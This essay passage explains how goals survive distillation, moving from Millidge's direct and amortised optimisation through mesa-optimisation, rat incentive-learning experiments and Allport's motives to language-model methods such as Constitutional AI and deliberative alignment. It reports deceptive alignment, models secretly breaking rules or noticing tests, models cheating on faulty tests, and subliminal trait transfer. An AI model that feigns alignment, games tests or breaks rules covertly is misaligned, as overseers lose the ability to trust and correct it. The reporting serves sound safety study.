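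More training would eventually correct the network. After one batch of games, the new rule affects the value targets for even the earliest positions. But the program will have played those games largely for the old goal, so it will need many more rounds of training.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge described this contrast as one between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser searches for the best action in the situation in front of it, while an amortised optimiser is a fast policy distilled from solved examples. The word "amortised" refers to spreading the cost of training over all the later uses. In simplified form:

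direct: a* = the action a that maximises U(s, a)

amortised: θ* = the weights θ that minimise Σ loss(a*(s), π_θ(s))

Here U(s, a) measures how well action a serves the goal in situation s, π_θ is the policy with weights θ, and the sum runs over the training situations. The first formula includes U, so a new goal changes the answer immediately. The second includes only the solutions a*(s), which an earlier search found using the old U. The policy will therefore keep choosing actions that suit the old goal until somebody supplies new solutions.

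On safety, Millidge concluded that designers control a direct optimiser mainly through the goal they give it, because with enough computation it can behave in ways unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser's behaviour depends on its examples and on how it generalises, which gives designers a second means of control. He also thought sudden jumps in ability were less likely in amortised systems. He expected advanced AI to combine the two kinds, as people do.

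However, an amortised policy trained on good solutions to a bad goal will pursue that goal. Training on solved examples might also produce a network that optimises internally. Millidge accepted this possibility but thought that a fixed number of layers made it difficult. Readers of his essay replied that nobody knows what an internal optimiser needs. Later evidence of look-ahead in Leela's chess network suggests that a network can do at least part of this optimisation in a single pass.

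### When training produces another optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined when this could happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its inventor did the searching for a good design.

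If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, there are two objectives. The base objective is the one training uses to score the network. The mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") is the one the network uses in its own search. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores during training.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It may learn to search for doors or for red things, and either objective earns full reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the furniture. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained that observing the agent in training could not distinguish the two objectives, because they produce identical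 behaviour there. He also described a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which an agent understands that it is in training and behaves as its trainers want so that it can pursue its own objective later.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why varied tasks might favour an internal search. Training can spend its effort on ready-made responses, which it must divide among all the kinds of situation the agent will face, or on building a search that works in every one. The total optimisation applied to each situation is

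(P − f(x)) / N + x

where P is the total effort of training, N the number of kinds of situation, x the amount of optimisation the agent does for itself, and f(x) the cost of building an agent that can do it. The unit is the bit, which represents cutting the set of candidates in half.

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5. Ready-made responses then supply 997.5 bits per situation, and the agent's own search adds only 5. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50. Ready-made responses then supply only 75 bits per situation, and the agent's search adds 50, which is 40% of the total.

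Pressure to keep the network small should also favour search inside it, because a general method takes less space than a long list of answers. Pressure to answer quickly should work against this, and so should a search that programmers have already built into the system. Both of these opposing conditions apply when AlphaZero trains its network, since the network has to answer in one pass and the tree search does much of the planning.

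Some readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues that sets out the same argument, doubted that the pressure towards search is strong. One argued that a large enough collection of learned rules could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another replied with a game in which players take turns adding a letter to a string, and a computer scrambles the string after each turn with a function that has no usable pattern. The only way to find out who will win is to work through the possible letters. The first reader agreed about that game but didn't think realistic tasks resemble it.

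A deeper problem raised in the same discussion is that people have broad abilities but don't seem to have one fixed objective that those abilities serve. Someone may set out to raise a family and later decide to devote her life to public service. If trained systems are similar, there may be no clear answer to what their mesa-objective is. The studies of trained networks don't settle this, because evidence that a network represents later moves isn't evidence that it also represents an objective and scores those moves against it.

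### Pointing a search at a new goal

If a network did contain a search with a separate objective, someone might be able to replace the objective and keep the search. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the network's internal concept of the goal they want it to pursue, find the part that searches, and connect the two. The plan assumes that the network has a suitable concept and that its search can work towards many goals. As Wentworth acknowledges, it also leaves open which goal to choose.

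Wentworth thinks people have a search of this kind. A colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, handle complaints from neighbours and ship books abroad before Christmas, and worked out how to do each. But Wentworth adds that most people act on stored answers most of the time and, if pressed, aren't sure what to aim the search at.

A commenter objected that an efficient search depends on shortcuts that suit only one goal. Suppose someone wanted the chess engine Stockfish to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. Its search could in principle pursue that goal, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Finding equally good shortcuts for the new goal would probably take a new course of learning.

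Wentworth had answered a similar objection by pointing out that some shortcuts depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful guide to any destination, and a program can derive it by solving an easier version of the maze without walls. He also expects a general search to generate many of its shortcuts as it needs them.

Where an agent's goals reside after distillation probably depends on what the agent has stored. Straight-line distances stay valid when the destination changes, and so does a geodesic map like the one in Sagiv and colleagues' theory of replay. AlphaZero's value output mixes knowledge of the board with the goal of winning, and changing one entry can't give it a new goal. If someone changed the goal only in the search, the program would attack and then avoid giving checkmate.

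### Rats that have to taste a drink again

An animal's search also has to stop somewhere, usually at an outcome such as food or water. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others have found that rats often need to have tasted a food or drink while hungry or thirsty before they can plan according to what it is worth to them in that state. They call this incentive learning.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, gave 32 rats a sweet or starchy drink before training. Half drank it while thirsty, and half after drinking as much water as they liked. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the same drink. Before the test, half of each group had unlimited water. During the test, the lever produced nothing.

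| State when first given the drink | State at test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Rats that weren't thirsty pressed the lever less only if they had previously tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty. Although each group had only eight rats, the difference between this group and the other three was statistically significant. Those three, which included the non-thirsty rats without that experience, didn't differ reliably from one another. When the lever produced the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed at lower rates relative to training than the thirsty rats did.

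A second experiment, with 36 rats, ruled out a general loss of energy as the explanation. Each rat first tasted one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to pull a chain for one and press a lever for the other. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they reduced mainly the action that had produced the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. They must have known which action led to which drink, and they applied the lower value to the right one.

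The same rule seems to hold in both directions and for other needs. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a review, reports that rats trained when full don't press more when hungry until they have eaten the food while hungry. Devaluation by illness, which many tests use, may also need this step. In some experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had become ill after drinking sugar water worked less for it only if they had tasted it again since.

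These rats resemble the chess program with the reversed rule. They know what their action will produce, but they judge that outcome by a value they learned earlier, which was right for the state they were in at the time. A planner can therefore be fully flexible about how to reach an outcome while relying on an old judgement of what the outcome is worth.

Habit doesn't easily explain the result, because tasting the drink before training was enough to make the later action sensitive to thirst. Habit may still limit the effect of a new taste. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that when rats tasted the food in the new state after training, the size of the effect depended on how long they had trained. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* studied incentive learning in mice, and its title attributes the update to the orbital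 frontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

Some needs can bypass this learning. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses rats that had always found very salty water unpleasant. When experimenters deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats behaved as if they already knew that the water would now be good. The two results may concern different kinds of behaviour. The salt experiment measured attraction to a cue that had signalled salty water, and the review of reward notes that learned responses to cues, unlike goal-directed actions, respond directly to a change of need.

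### Means that become ends

A search can stop at an outcome that an animal has learned to value rather than one it was born wanting. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that values learned by simple association can become goals for later planning. His main evidence is an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats first learned that a signal preceded sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with illness. Afterwards, the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal.

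The rats learned a new action to obtain something that had once been useful only because food followed it. They hadn't pressed the lever for sugar before, so they can't have been repeating an old habit of pressing. They also no longer liked the sugar, so they weren't pressing to get it.

A related experiment by Robert Rescorla suggests that such values become more independent of the original reward as they get further from it. Rats learned that a light preceded food, and then that a tone preceded the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The experimenters measured the rats' reactions to the signals but didn't test whether the rats would work to hear the tone.

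Rigoli suggests that animals evolved this kind of learning because planning all the way to a final reward is often impossible. His example is chess, where a player who can't calculate as far as checkmate can aim for a position she has learned to value, such as one with an exposed enemy king. AlphaZero's value output serves the same purpose. Its search favors positions with a high stored value, regardless of why they gained that value during training.

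In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Gordon Allport argued more broadly that people's adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for it years later, when he is a wealthy banker. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when nobody will notice and careful work costs him money.

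Allport also cited evidence from animals. Rats that learned a task while hungry often went on performing it when full. Others kept to a long route after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, an irritant on rats' ears made them scratch, and they still scratched unusually often a month later, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation by then.

Allport's evidence mixes possible habits with desires that can guide new plans. A rat that follows an old route may only have a habit, which could form without any value at all. The banker who misses the sea can buy a boat, move to the coast or retire early, so his longing guides new plans. A means has become an end only if the agent will find new ways to get it, as Parkinson's rats did with the lever. The human examples may also involve rewards that Allport didn't consider. The sailor may have discovered that he enjoys sailing, in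 which case the sea's appeal didn't come from his wages.

### What a student inherits

So far the goal has been a rule for scoring outcomes, but developers of language models also try to distil aims that nobody can write as a score, such as being helpful or avoiding harm. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a form of expert iteration with no external reward. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions.

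"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" describes a method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the model is then trained on the person's combined answer. The goal enters through the way the person splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments, a simple program took the person's place, and the model learned to solve five kinds of algorithmic problem without seeing the correct answers to the full questions. One problem was to find where an item ends up after 16 repeats of the same shuffle, which can be split into finding where it goes after eight shuffles and then where it goes from there after eight more. The tests had clear right answers, so they don't show whether a less definite goal would be preserved over many rounds in which each model may pick up the last one's mistakes.

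Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022, distils written principles into a model. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers teaches the model to produce similar ones straight away. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgements supply a reward for further training. The trained model doesn't need to read the principles before it answers, so editing them won't change its behaviour without retraining.

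Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains the student to keep reasoning before it answers. The teacher has safety rules in its prompt and writes out reasoning that refers to them. The student trains on this reasoning and the answers without seeing the rules in its prompt, so it learns to recall them and reason about them. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used a version of the method to discourage models from secretly breaking rules. In tests unlike the training, it reduced the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which makes such actions less likely, so its aims may have changed less than these figures suggest.

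Reasoning can also pass on unwanted aims, even when every answer is right. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave a model programming tasks with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat, for example by writing code that only satisfied a faulty test. They discarded every solution that cheated, removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions. The model then cheated more often than before. The reasoning in its honest solutions had focused on the tests and how to pass them, and the researchers concluded that training had strengthened this way of thinking. A filter that checks only answers, like STaR's, would have accepted all of these examples.

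Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes acquires the obsession. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which used owls instead of cats, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%.

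Shared weights can explain how a student trained only on a teacher's numbers also acquires the teacher's preferences. Suppose a model starts with two weights, both 0. Its output is their sum, and its preference for cats equals the second weight. The teacher is a copy whose second weight has been changed to 1, so it outputs 1. A student that starts from 0 and 0 must raise its output to 1 to match. If training divides the correction equally, both weights rise to 0.5, and the student also acquires half the teacher's preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small training steps, provided that teacher and student start with the same weights. In their experiments, the effect usually disappeared when the two came from different base models.

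The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but according to the paper, OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains them, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation covers those results. If it does cover them, training all the weights may carry less risk. Where the effect occurs, methods like Constitutional AI meet its main condition, because the teacher is usually the student with different instructions.
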